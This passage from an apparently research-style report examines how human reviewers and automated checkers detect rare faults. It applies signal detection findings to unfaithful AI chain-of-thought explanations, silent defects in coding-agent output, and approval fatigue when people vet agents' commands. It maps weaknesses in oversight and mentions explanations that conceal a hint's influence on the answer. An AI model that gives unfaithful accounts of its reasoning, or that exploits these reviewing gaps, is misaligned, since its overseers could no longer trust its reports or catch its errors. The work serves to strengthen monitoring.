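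The rarity of each kind of target may matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs in which players of a game looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to see. If the result carries over to explanations, reviewers who often see arithmetic slips could keep catching them while missing the occasional undisclosed hint.

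Inattention might produce some of these misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Lapses of attention can look like a higher criterion, because someone who accepts an item without looking at it produces neither a hit nor a false alarm. But lapses also lower d′. A person with a d′ of 2 and no bias who accepted 30% of items without looking would have a measured d′ of about 1.45 and a criterion of 0.50. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in d′, so lapses probably don't explain the whole effect, although their confidence interval includes a modest fall.

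### What people learn about their mistakes

In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, rarity changed people's criterion more in experiments where they learned after each trial whether they were right. The extra change was 0.97 in Hedges' g (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). This result is weak on its own, because the researchers ran 24 such analyses and about one would be expected to be significant by chance. Feedback after each block of trials made no significant difference, but all the data on that came from one publication.

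Experiments that compare people with and without feedback on the same task are more convincing. The table summarises several that Caruso and colleagues review.

| Task | Rare targets, with feedback | Rare targets, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying cancerous blood cells | More reluctant to report a target | No significant change |
| Spotting road hazards | More reluctant | No low-prevalence effect |
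| Matching unfamiliar faces | More reluctant | No low-prevalence effect |
| Judging skin lesions | More reluctant | Slightly readier to report a target |
| Sorting items that vary along a continuum | More reluctant | Readier |

When targets are rare, people who get feedback learn nearly every time that there was nothing to find, so they come to expect nothing. Without feedback, they have only their own answers to go by. Caruso and colleagues suggest that a long run of "no" answers can make people doubt their idea of the target and start to count things as targets that they would have rejected before.

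In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) asked students to say whether each of 1,000 dots, which ranged from purple to blue, was blue. When blue dots became rare, the students began to call purple dots blue. This also happened when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they paid participants to judge consistently.

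Another of their experiments is more relevant to explanations because people judged written material. Eighty-four students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. The proposals averaged about 25 words, and a separate group had rated how ethical each one was. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from 33.3% to about 4%. These students began to reject ambiguous proposals that they would have approved earlier, while students who saw a steady share did not.

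In signal detection terms, the students' criterion fell. We can't call the extra rejections false alarms, because the ethics of an ambiguous proposal are a matter of opinion. A reviewer deciding whether a missing step matters also makes a judgment call, and might become stricter too. Someone checking whether 15 × 20 = 310 has less room to become stricter.

Reviewers also seldom learn whether an AI explanation was faithful. They may discover that an answer was wrong, but they need experiments on the model to find out whether the explanation misstated the answer's cause. The automated method in *Would this change your answer?* runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour it investigates, for roughly $1–2. Even then, many of the resulting explanations are probably partly wrong or miss important causes.

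If an organisation investigates only flagged explanations, its reviewers learn about their false alarms but never about their misses. With Park and colleagues' rates for omissions and a base rate of 1%, about 39 of every 40 flags would be false alarms. Reviewers would probably learn to flag less. Kunar and colleagues found the opposite effect when they falsely told people that they were missing about 40% of cancers. People reported more cancers, and d′ did not change significantly. However, nobody in that experiment received feedback only on the items they had flagged.

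### Known rarity and majority votes

Being told that faults are rare can also make people reluctant to flag them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students received feedback during practice but not in the main task. Before each block of 80 pictures, they were told what share of the cells were cancerous. One group completed two blocks at 50% and then twelve at 10%.

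At 10% prevalence, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Knowing the base rate was apparently enough to produce a low-prevalence effect without feedback. This fits the idea that feedback works partly by revealing how rare targets are. A reviewer who hears that 99% of a model's explanations are faithful may likewise miss more of the unfaithful ones.

Organisations often try to reduce errors by having several people judge each item and taking the majority's answer. Epping and colleagues simulated this by drawing seven judgments of each picture at random. In most conditions, voting reduced both misses and false alarms, but when prevalence was 10%, it increased the miss rate.

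A simple model shows why. If each person is right with probability p and judges independently, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p when p is between zero and one half. If every student had a 51.1% chance of missing a cancerous cell, a majority vote would miss it 51.7% of the time with three students and 52.4% with seven. The increase is small, but adding reviewers doesn't help when most of them miss the fault.

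Park and colleagues' readers missed 61% of omissions, even without being told that flaws were rare. If seven independent readers with the same miss and false-alarm rates took a majority vote, they would miss 72% of omissions, but their false-alarm rate would be 1.4%, down from 15.5% for a single reader. If 1% of explanations had omissions, 17% of the group's flags would be right, compared with 2.5% of a single reader's. Voting would help real readers less because they tend to find the same explanations suspicious, so their errors aren't independent.

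### From visual search to reading explanations

Applying the low-prevalence effect to AI explanations is an inference, because the evidence comes mainly from people looking at letters, bags, X-rays, faces and cells, not reviewing a model's reasoning. In a fast search task, people can press the "no target" key out of habit or stop looking too soon. Someone who reads an argument line by line probably has fewer chances to respond out of habit, but can still stop checking too soon.

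The effect also appears when people judge a single face pair or blood cell, so it doesn't depend on searching a crowded picture and is more likely to apply to reading. But in the one experiment here that used written material, rarity made people reject more. Reviewers who know that unfaithful explanations are rare will probably flag fewer explanations. Those who get no feedback and don't know the base rate may flag as many as before, or more.

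The table shows how much this would matter for a reviewer with Park and colleagues' d′ of 0.75 for omissions. It covers a hypothetical set of 1,000 explanations, 10 of them faulty, with the criterion shifted by half a standard deviation in each direction.

| Reviewer's threshold | Criterion c | Hits | False alarms | Predictive value of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags more readily | 0.14 | 5.9 | 300 | 1.9% |
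| As measured | 0.64 | 3.9 | 153 | 2.5% |
| Flags less readily | 1.14 | 2.2 | 64 | 3.3% |

The more cautious reviewer catches just over a third as many unfaithful explanations as the reviewer who flags most readily, and about 97% of the cautious reviewer's flags are still false alarms.

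## How detection changes over long review sessions

Reviewers who judge explanations carefully at the start of a session may do worse an hour later. Psychologists call the fall in detections during a monitoring session the vigilance decrement. Most of the evidence for it comes from studies of people watching for brief signals at a fixed pace, which is very different from reading an explanation. Whether reviewers' detection falls similarly depends on what causes the decrement.

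### Mackworth's clock

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the laboratory version of their job that Mackworth built. People watched a pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 steps.

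In a two-hour session, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies. Later studies with other tasks found that at least half of the total loss usually occurs within the first 15 minutes.

A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes fully restored performance. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that feedback could also reduce or eliminate the decline in some conditions. In another condition, people knew they might receive instructions by telephone. After an hour, one message told them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. But a warning to expect more signals whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone" had no effect.

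Klein and Feltmate count the phone call as a helpful interruption and write that urging people to be attentive did nothing. Since the call both interrupted people and urged them on, the experiment can't show which of the two helped.

### Caution, lost sensitivity or inattention

Mackworth counted only detections, so his results are consistent with several causes. In 1963, two teams used signal detection theory to look for the cause and reached different conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a signal as the session went on, which raises the criterion c. Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people became worse at telling signals from other events, which lowers d′. Klein and Feltmate point out that, oddly, the hit rate in Broadbent and Gregory's study didn't fall.

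One proposed explanation for the disagreement is the event rate, meaning how many items people must judge per minute, whether or not they contain a signal, but it can't explain the disagreement alone. Jane Mackworth and Taylor's participants responded every 5 seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. Perhaps a high event rate gradually reduces sensitivity, while a low one only makes people more cautious. But in 1965 Broadbent and Gregory showed people a flash every 3.5 seconds and again found no fall in d′.

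In 1979, Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard held in memory. To test this, he had some people listen for a tone hidden in a burst of noise and others for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, which they had to remember. Sensitivity fell only when people had to remember the usual tone and the sounds came at the faster of two rates, 30 per minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, as they would if everyone became more cautious.

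A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues contradicted this rule. It combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell over time in the vast majority, including some where events came slowly and participants didn't have to remember anything.

People may also look away, daydream or doze for stretches of a session. These lapses can make them seem both more cautious and less sensitive, like the reviewer in the previous section who accepted 30% of items without looking.

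Researchers can separate these causes by varying the strength of the signals. A more cautious person misses more of the faint signals but still reports the obvious ones, whereas someone whose attention has lapsed misses obvious ones too. The first study to use this method found that all three causes contributed. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies have found only caution and lapses to be reliable causes.

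### Why very low false-alarm rates hide the cause

The false-alarm rate should show whether people have become more cautious or less sensitive, as with reviewers who defer to a machine. But in many vigilance tasks people make almost no false alarms to begin with, so the rate can't fall much even if they become more cautious.

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 faulty and 100 sound items in each half of a session. The reviewer's true d′ is 4 throughout, but the true criterion rises from 1 to 1.5. The table shows the likely results, with d′ and c calculated using the log-linear correction.

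| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 84 | 69 |
| False alarms | 0 | 0 |
| Measured d′ | 3.56 | 3.07 |
| Measured c | 0.80 | 1.04 |

Measured d′ falls by about 0.5 even though the reviewer has lost no ability. The reviewer's extra caution should have lowered the false-alarm rate, but that rate was already too close to zero for a test of this size to show a change. The correction therefore gives the same z(F) in both halves, so measured d′ falls by the full drop in z(H), while measured c rises by only half that amount.

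If the reviewer had started with a false-alarm rate of 31%, the same increase in caution would have lowered it to 16%, a drop that is easy to detect. An experiment to separate the causes therefore needs a task in which people make a fair number of false alarms from the start.

Thomson and colleagues used lures, harmless items that resemble the target, to test whether sensitivity falls over time. Participants watched a stream of words for the names of four-legged animals. Most of the other words named everyday objects, but for one group some named animals without four legs. When the researchers counted every word, sensitivity appeared to fall over time. When they compared only the targets with the lures, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive. Klein and Feltmate agree that very low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but they think it goes too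 far to reject such declines in all vigilance tasks.

In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) recommend a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on the screen slightly too long, such as 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800. Detections fall within about three minutes, so researchers can produce the decline many times in one visit and collect more data. False alarms are rare in the usual version. Skinner and Giesbrecht suggest increasing their number by making targets more common or by changing the instructions or rewards so that people respond more readily.

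Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025), in *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, gave a version of this task to 56 people, with targets making up 10%, 15% or 20% of images. Per unit of time, d′ fell by 0.093 and the criterion rose by 0.052. They conclude that both sensitivity and caution changed. However, because the criterion rose by about half as much as d′ fell, z(F), the z-score of the false-alarm rate, hardly moved. This pattern could come from a real loss of sensitivity, or from greater caution with a false-alarm rate that stayed near zero, as in the table above.

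### From brief signals to text that stays on the screen

An explanation stays on the screen until the reviewer decides, whereas a skipped step on Mackworth's clock was gone within a second. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections don't decline when signals remain visible. Reviewing explanations is also much slower. Parasuraman's rule applied to events at most 2.5 seconds apart, while participants in Levy and colleagues' study spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, looking for causes in a model's reasoning.

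Whether detection declines over time may also depend on the kind of judgment. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley tested judgments about meaning instead of faint sights or sounds. Every 1.5 seconds, people saw four three-digit numbers and decided whether they came from a set averaging 490 or one averaging 510. Among the 180 people in the analysis, hit and false-alarm rates hardly changed over 12 minutes. The estimated share of trials on which people weren't paying attention rose only from 5% to 7%, and they became slightly better at judging the numbers. Twelve minutes is short, but the same laboratory had found a clear decline in that time with visual signals.

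The best evidence from self-paced work comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed decisions by 360 specialists who read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The specialists spent as long as they liked on each woman's images, typically 36 seconds, and chose when to take breaks.

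In a study of specialists checking women's images for cancer, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the first woman to 3.24% at the 200th when they worked without a break of 20 minutes or more. The average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds, while cancer detection didn't change significantly. In part of the study, two specialists read the same women's images in opposite orders. Recalls fell over the session for both, so the order of the patients can't explain the result.

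Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that performance improved during the session. Unnecessary tests certainly became less common, but the evidence that detection held steady is weaker than it looks. The odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five women whose scans were read, with a 95% confidence interval from a 0.6% fall to a 0.08% rise. Over 200 women, that compounds to a fall of about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

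These figures would fit readers becoming slightly more cautious about recalling patients. The drop in recalls corresponds to a threshold about 0.2 standard deviations higher, at which a reader who had caught 80% of cancers would catch about 74%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour a change in threshold as the explanation. They describe a Norwegian study in which cancer detections fell by 5% and false alarms by 19% over the first 100 cases.

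Breaks seem to undo part of this change. The specialists recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes. If reviewers of AI explanations respond in the same way, a break will make them more likely to flag an explanation, producing more false alarms as well as more hits.

### Reviewing an AI agent's code

Software developers increasingly review the work of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), asking about times they had accepted AI output without checking it carefully. Several said they checked less after a run of good results. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched YouTube while an agent worked. Some noticed the lapse only after a visible error,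 such as a citation to an article that didn't exist.

These interviews show how people remember disengaging but don't measure a detection rate, so the researchers ran an experiment in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that caused the supplied checks to fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants therefore had to detect wrong outputs rather than unfaithful explanations.

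People fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). This is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, but they had seen their first-round results before the second round, so they knew that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. They checked beyond the required tests about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91%). They improved because they recognised more of the defects, which suggests they had learned what to look for.

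Extra checking was a poor sign that people had detected a defect. Across both rounds, they did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, but they produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and they misread that evidence in five of those. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect in place, they still rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

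A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive because only six people contributed to the second figure and some defects were far easier to find than others. If it holds up, how carefully people review may depend more on what the AI just did than on how long the session has run.

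### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents also ask for permission before they run commands or change files. Each request stays on the screen until the user answers, as an explanation would, but it interrupts work the user wants to finish. Developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Claude Code users approve 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness.

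The software vendor Hyrax reports more direct figures from a test by Anthropic. People blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. These figures are second-hand, and Anthropic used the test to support an automatic alternative to human approval. Still, they show a large decline in a task where people set their own pace, and Broadbent's conclusion about visible signals wouldn't predict that decline.

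The hit rates alone can't show why people blocked less. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands early in the session, in line with the 97% approval rate. The table shows how each possible cause would affect that figure.

| | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% |
| Later, if people demand more evidence | 5% | 0.5% |
| Later, if people approve 70% of requests unread | 5% | 0.9% |
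| Later, if people read less closely and sensitivity falls | 5% | 3% |

Researchers would need several hundred safe commands from late in the session to distinguish a loss of sensitivity from the other two causes, a change in caution and approving commands without reading them. To distinguish those two from each other, they would need thousands of safe commands, or a few commands so obviously dangerous that anyone who read them would refuse. The developers' accounts of clicking through familiar requests suggest that unread approvals are the more likely of the two.

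## Ways to improve detection that have been tested

Most of the remedies researchers have tested make people more willing to flag faults but no better at recognising them, so false alarms rise along with hits. A few do seem to improve recognition, mainly by pooling several people's judgments or by telling an automated checker exactly what to look for. Only one of the studies below, which tested automated checkers, used explanations that experts had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. The others tested how well people or models spot rare targets, wrong advice or visible flaws.

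### Planting known faults

If reviewers miss faults because faults are rare, an organisation can make them more common by planting some. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one, mainly to train them and monitor their performance.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. Students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and gave feedback after each one. With these added, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

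False alarms didn't increase, so Becker and colleagues conclude that sensitivity rose and the criterion didn't change. That argument is weak on its own, because a change in criterion is hard to detect when people make almost no false alarms. In a later experiment, planted targets raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. If the false-alarm rate had started at 1%, a change in criterion large enough to produce those extra hits would have raised the false-alarm rate only to 1.8%.

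Eye movements from the later experiment are better evidence. The 32 students searched for either a T or an O, and 80% of the planted targets were the same letter. With planted targets, the share of real targets that students missed without looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%. The share they looked at but missed didn't change significantly, although it should have fallen if they had become readier to call something a target. Students began with items that resembled the more frequently planted letter, and they didn't look at more items before giving up.

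When every planted target was the same letter, the benefit did not extend to finding the other letter. If this carries over to explanations, reviewers who often see planted arithmetic errors may catch more of those errors but no more undisclosed hints. Planted items would therefore have to resemble the unfaithful explanations that reviewers need to catch.

In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had less success with targets that were hard to recognise. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram separately and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether a single reader who also saw planted targets could do better for the same amount of work. Their participants, mostly students, searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a target. Planted targets, which the participants knew about, raised that share to 44%. Up to two reviewers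 then checked whatever the single reader had flagged, and a flag counted if either agreed.

When the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, the planted targets probably raised the hit rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. The planted targets must have made people considerably more willing to flag images. If people had flagged equally often under both arrangements, double reading would have reported more images both with and without targets, because two initial readers could flag each image. Only 14 people served as initial readers, so the estimates are rough, but Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

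The two studies are compatible because Becker and colleagues compared people with and without planted targets, whereas Chen and Howe compared planted targets with a second reader. A T is also easy to recognise once someone looks at it, but a fuzzy disc isn't. Chen and Howe suggest that planted targets may reduce misses with little downside when people can tell targets from the background. Planted targets might therefore help a reviewer who overlooks a contradiction while skimming, but a reviewer who reads every line and sees nothing wrong will probably just flag more explanations, both faithful and unfaithful.

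### Changing the feedback

Negative feedback about misses can also shift the criterion. It did when Kunar and colleagues falsely told people that they were missing many cancers, but false alarms increased. Telling people that they were doing slightly better than average made no difference. In a second experiment, the researchers gave false feedback about both misses and false alarms, hoping to reduce both, but misses didn't fall and false alarms increased.

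An employer could hardly keep lying to its reviewers, but it can choose which items they get honest feedback on. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. They asked 290 users to judge whether white blood cells were cancerous. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. The rest represented the real workload, and 20% of the cells in them were cancerous.

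Of the cells with feedback, 20% were also cancerous for some users and 50% for others. The balanced feedback lowered the miss rate on the real workload and raised the false-alarm rate, as a lower criterion would. This is an easy way to correct reviewers who flag too few items, if the organisation has enough items with known answers and considers misses worse than false alarms.

### Averaging probability ratings

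Half the users in the same experiment gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. Individually, they made about as many errors as the others. The probabilities helped when Epping and colleagues combined nine people's judgments of each image. With feedback that matched the 20% workload, majority votes missed 28% of the cancerous cells, and averaged probabilities missed considerably fewer. An average can reflect how sure each person is, which a majority vote ignores. If four people are 90% sure that a cell is cancerous and five put the chance at 40%, the majority vote is no, but the average probability is 62%.

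The researchers then used the images with known answers to correct the probabilities. If p is the original rating, the corrected rating f satisfies:

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here α stretches or compresses the ratings, and β moves them all up or down. The table gives approximate results for users who received the 20% feedback, with d′ and c calculated from the average rates.

| Judgment | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
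|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| One person, corrected | 58% | 3% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Nine people, each corrected, with the average corrected again | 9% | 3% | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Correcting each person's ratings made them miss more cancerous cells, even though the correction worked as intended. When cancer is rare, a doubtful cell is probably healthy, so an accurate rating for it falls below 50%. But the averages of these corrected ratings were far too low: about 75% of the cells with averages between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Nine people who each see modest signs of cancer provide much stronger evidence than one, and a plain average doesn't reflect that. The second correction raised the averages to match the known answers.

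The higher d′ came from pooling nine people's judgments, not from the second correction. As long as α is positive, the formula keeps the images in the same order of suspicion, so correcting the averages has the same effect as lowering the cut-off from 50%. This method requires nine judgments per item and a set of items with known answers. Pooling would also do little to help detect unfaithful explanations that read exactly like faithful ones, since all nine people would lack the same evidence.

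### Warnings and instructions to distrust

A warning is easy to add, and many AI products already display one. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify tissue samples for an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples. It was wrong on 10 of them, all of which had 40% dark cells. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about its accuracy.

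In the second half of the trials with wrong advice, students who had read about the 20% error rate made fewer mistakes than those who had read nothing. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups wasn't significant.

Students who had read nothing about accuracy made the most mistakes on these samples, yet they estimated the AI's error rate better than the other groups. Their average estimate was 22.3%, and the true rate was 16.7%. Evidently, knowing how often an AI is wrong isn't enough to identify which answers to reject. In a later experiment with a more general warning, participants who were warned still made more errors than those who worked without the AI.

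These mistakes all concern samples on which the AI was wrong, so they can't separate sensitivity from criterion.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested 131 people at Paderborn University and online. They sorted geometric shapes into two types or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, first alone and then with simulated AI advice. The advice was right about 90% of the time at the start and end of the session, but its accuracy fell as low as 45% in the middle. Some participants read an instruction to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The others read a more neutral text, which also mentioned that the AI could make errors.

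The table shows how much the advice changed people's d′ compared with working alone. Here d′ measures how well they sorted the pictures or shapes, not how well they told right advice from wrong.

| Advice | Change in d′, cautious instruction | Change in d′, neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Correct advice | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Wrong advice | −0.64 | −0.68 |

Peters and Scharlau write that telling participants to distrust the AI worsened their performance, but the overall difference is tiny and the intervals around the two estimates overlap. The clearest effect is that participants told to distrust the AI gained slightly less from correct advice. Any protection against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from none. People accepted 77% of the advice after the cautious instruction and 78% after the neutral one, so the instruction hardly changed even how willing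 they were to reject advice in general.

### Making people think before they accept

Other remedies are meant to make people put in more effort, but some of the simplest have failed in visual search. Becker and colleagues describe experiments that made people wait before answering, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts of a display they hadn't examined. Neither removed the low-prevalence effect, and the eye tracker didn't even make people search more thoroughly. Kunar and colleagues had participants sign a pledge to do their best. The pledge reduced misses when people searched for letters but not when they searched mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers.

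Cognitive forcing uses the interface to make people think, for example by requiring them to give their own answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that such steps can reduce overreliance, which is accepting wrong AI advice. In signal detection terms, less overreliance is a higher hit rate, which could come from a lower criterion alone, meaning that people reject advice more readily. Two-sided explanations and systems that offer evidence without a recommendation are also meant to make people think, but they have not yet been shown to clearly improve sensitivity.

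People who have already reached their own answer often reject correct advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and judging news headlines. When the AI's advice contradicted their own judgment, people rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% if it was right. These rates give a d′ of only 0.43.

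### Deciding separately, with a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also works without AI advice, breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this by combining judgments that people had already made, so they haven't shown how it would work in a real workplace.

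Across the ten datasets, the method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The table compares how the two approaches settled disagreements, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Who settles the disagreement | Wrong AI answers rejected (H) | Right AI answers rejected (F) | d′ | c |
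|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person who received the advice | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| A second person deciding alone | 47% | 29% | 0.48 | 0.31 |

Berger and colleagues argue that AI advice produces poor results both because people can't tell good advice from bad and because they are reluctant to take it. Based on the table, the tie-breaker appears to correct mainly the reluctance. The second person was hardly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones, but sided with the AI far more often. This improved accuracy because the AI was right in most disagreements.

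Despite this improvement, tie-breakers caught fewer of the AI's mistakes than people with advice did. In every 1,000 cases, the AI was right in about 210 disagreements and wrong in about 130. People with advice would reject 139 right answers and accept 26 wrong ones, for a total of 165 errors. Tie-breakers would reject 61 right answers and accept 69 wrong ones, for a total of 130. AI advice does less harm than tie-breaking if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

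The method also depends on people being able to do the task themselves. Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and all the judgments are independent. The final answer is then right with probability:

ha + h²(1 − a) + ha(1 − h)

The method is right when the first person and the AI are both right, when the AI is wrong but the first person and the tie-breaker are right, or when the first person is wrong but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the method is right about 90% of the time.

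In one dataset, however, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The formula gives 69%, so following the AI would have been much better. In three of 16 comparisons, the tie-breaker method did worse than AI advice that included an explanation or other information, and all three came from this study.

In the drug-dose case, a pharmacist with the label could work out the dose before seeing the model's answer, and a second pharmacist could settle any disagreement. That would catch many wrong doses, but both pharmacists might be close to guessing about whether the professor's opinion produced the model's answer, like the people judging hotel reviews.

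### Automated checkers

Models can check far more of another model's reasoning than people can. Park and colleagues gave six models the same altered moral reasoning they had shown to people and asked the models to identify any errors. Detection rates across the models ranged from 30% to 68% for omissions, 70% to 94% for contradictions and 50% to 88% for hallucinations.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The researchers tried a generic question about factual or logical errors, a prompt that defined the three kinds of flaw, and one that also told the model to check for a missing premise. The table shows the results, with d′ in brackets.

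| Prompt | Sound reasoning flagged | Omissions flagged | Contradictions flagged | Hallucinations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic question | 20% | 31% (0.35) | 75% (1.52) | 82% (1.76) |
| With definitions | 20% | 79% (1.65) | 98% (2.90) | 99% (3.17) |
| Also told to look for missing premises | 50% | 90% (1.28) | 82% (0.92) | 80% (0.84) |

Adding definitions raised sensitivity to every kind of flaw without increasing false alarms. Also telling the model to look for missing premises helped it catch a few more omissions, but false alarms rose from 20% to 50%, apparently because the model became too quick to report missing premises, and d′ fell for all three kinds of flaw.

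These figures may overstate the checker's performance, because Park and colleagues had already screened the texts using a model with the same list of flaws and redone alterations that failed the check. A prompt with definitions helps only if its writer knows which flaws to expect.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* tested checkers on the reasoning that experts had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Some checkers were automatic measures, such as the score based on removing reasoning steps and a test of whether each step followed from the ones before it. When the answer was right, some of these measures had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 to 0.67, although two, including the step-removal score, worked only when their scores were reversed. When the answer was wrong, none did detectably better than chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a modest ability to detect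 unfaithfulness.

GPT-4o-mini did better as a judge. It read each question and explanation, without the correct answer, and rated how unfaithful the explanation was from 0 to 100. Its area under the curve was 0.830 when the answer was right and 0.679 when it was wrong (a d′ of about 1.35 and 0.66). To catch 80% of the unfaithful explanations, it would have to flag about 31% of the faithful ones when the answer was right and 57% when it was wrong.

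Wrong answers may be harder to judge because honest mistakes and unfaithful explanations can both contain bad reasoning, so a visible error no longer distinguishes them. The judge was weakest on these answers, where most of the labelled unfaithfulness occurred. The experts also worked from the text alone, so an omission that fooled both them and the judge would count as a success for the judge.

How well a checker works can depend on the unfaithful explanations used to train it. In the same paper, researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two models as they processed explanations. They produced one set of unfaithful explanations by telling a model to justify a given answer. The classifiers easily learned to recognise these, but this didn't help them recognise the explanations that experts had labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on explanations that concealed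 the influence of a hint did work on some of the experts' cases, depending on the model and the questions. Hint experiments may therefore also be a better source of planted items for human reviewers than explanations written to order.

### Why a second checker may miss the same faults

Adding a checker to a human reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. Suppose each rates how suspicious an explanation is, each has a d′ of 0.75, and someone averages their ratings. The average rating of unfaithful explanations is still 0.75 units higher than that of faithful ones, but some of the random variation cancels out. If r is the correlation between the two ratings among explanations of the same kind, the standard deviation falls from 1 to √[(1 + r)/2]. The combined sensitivity is therefore:

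d′ = 0.75 × √[2/(1 + r)]

The combined d′ is 1.06 if the ratings are uncorrelated and 0.87 if their correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.77, so the checker adds almost nothing.

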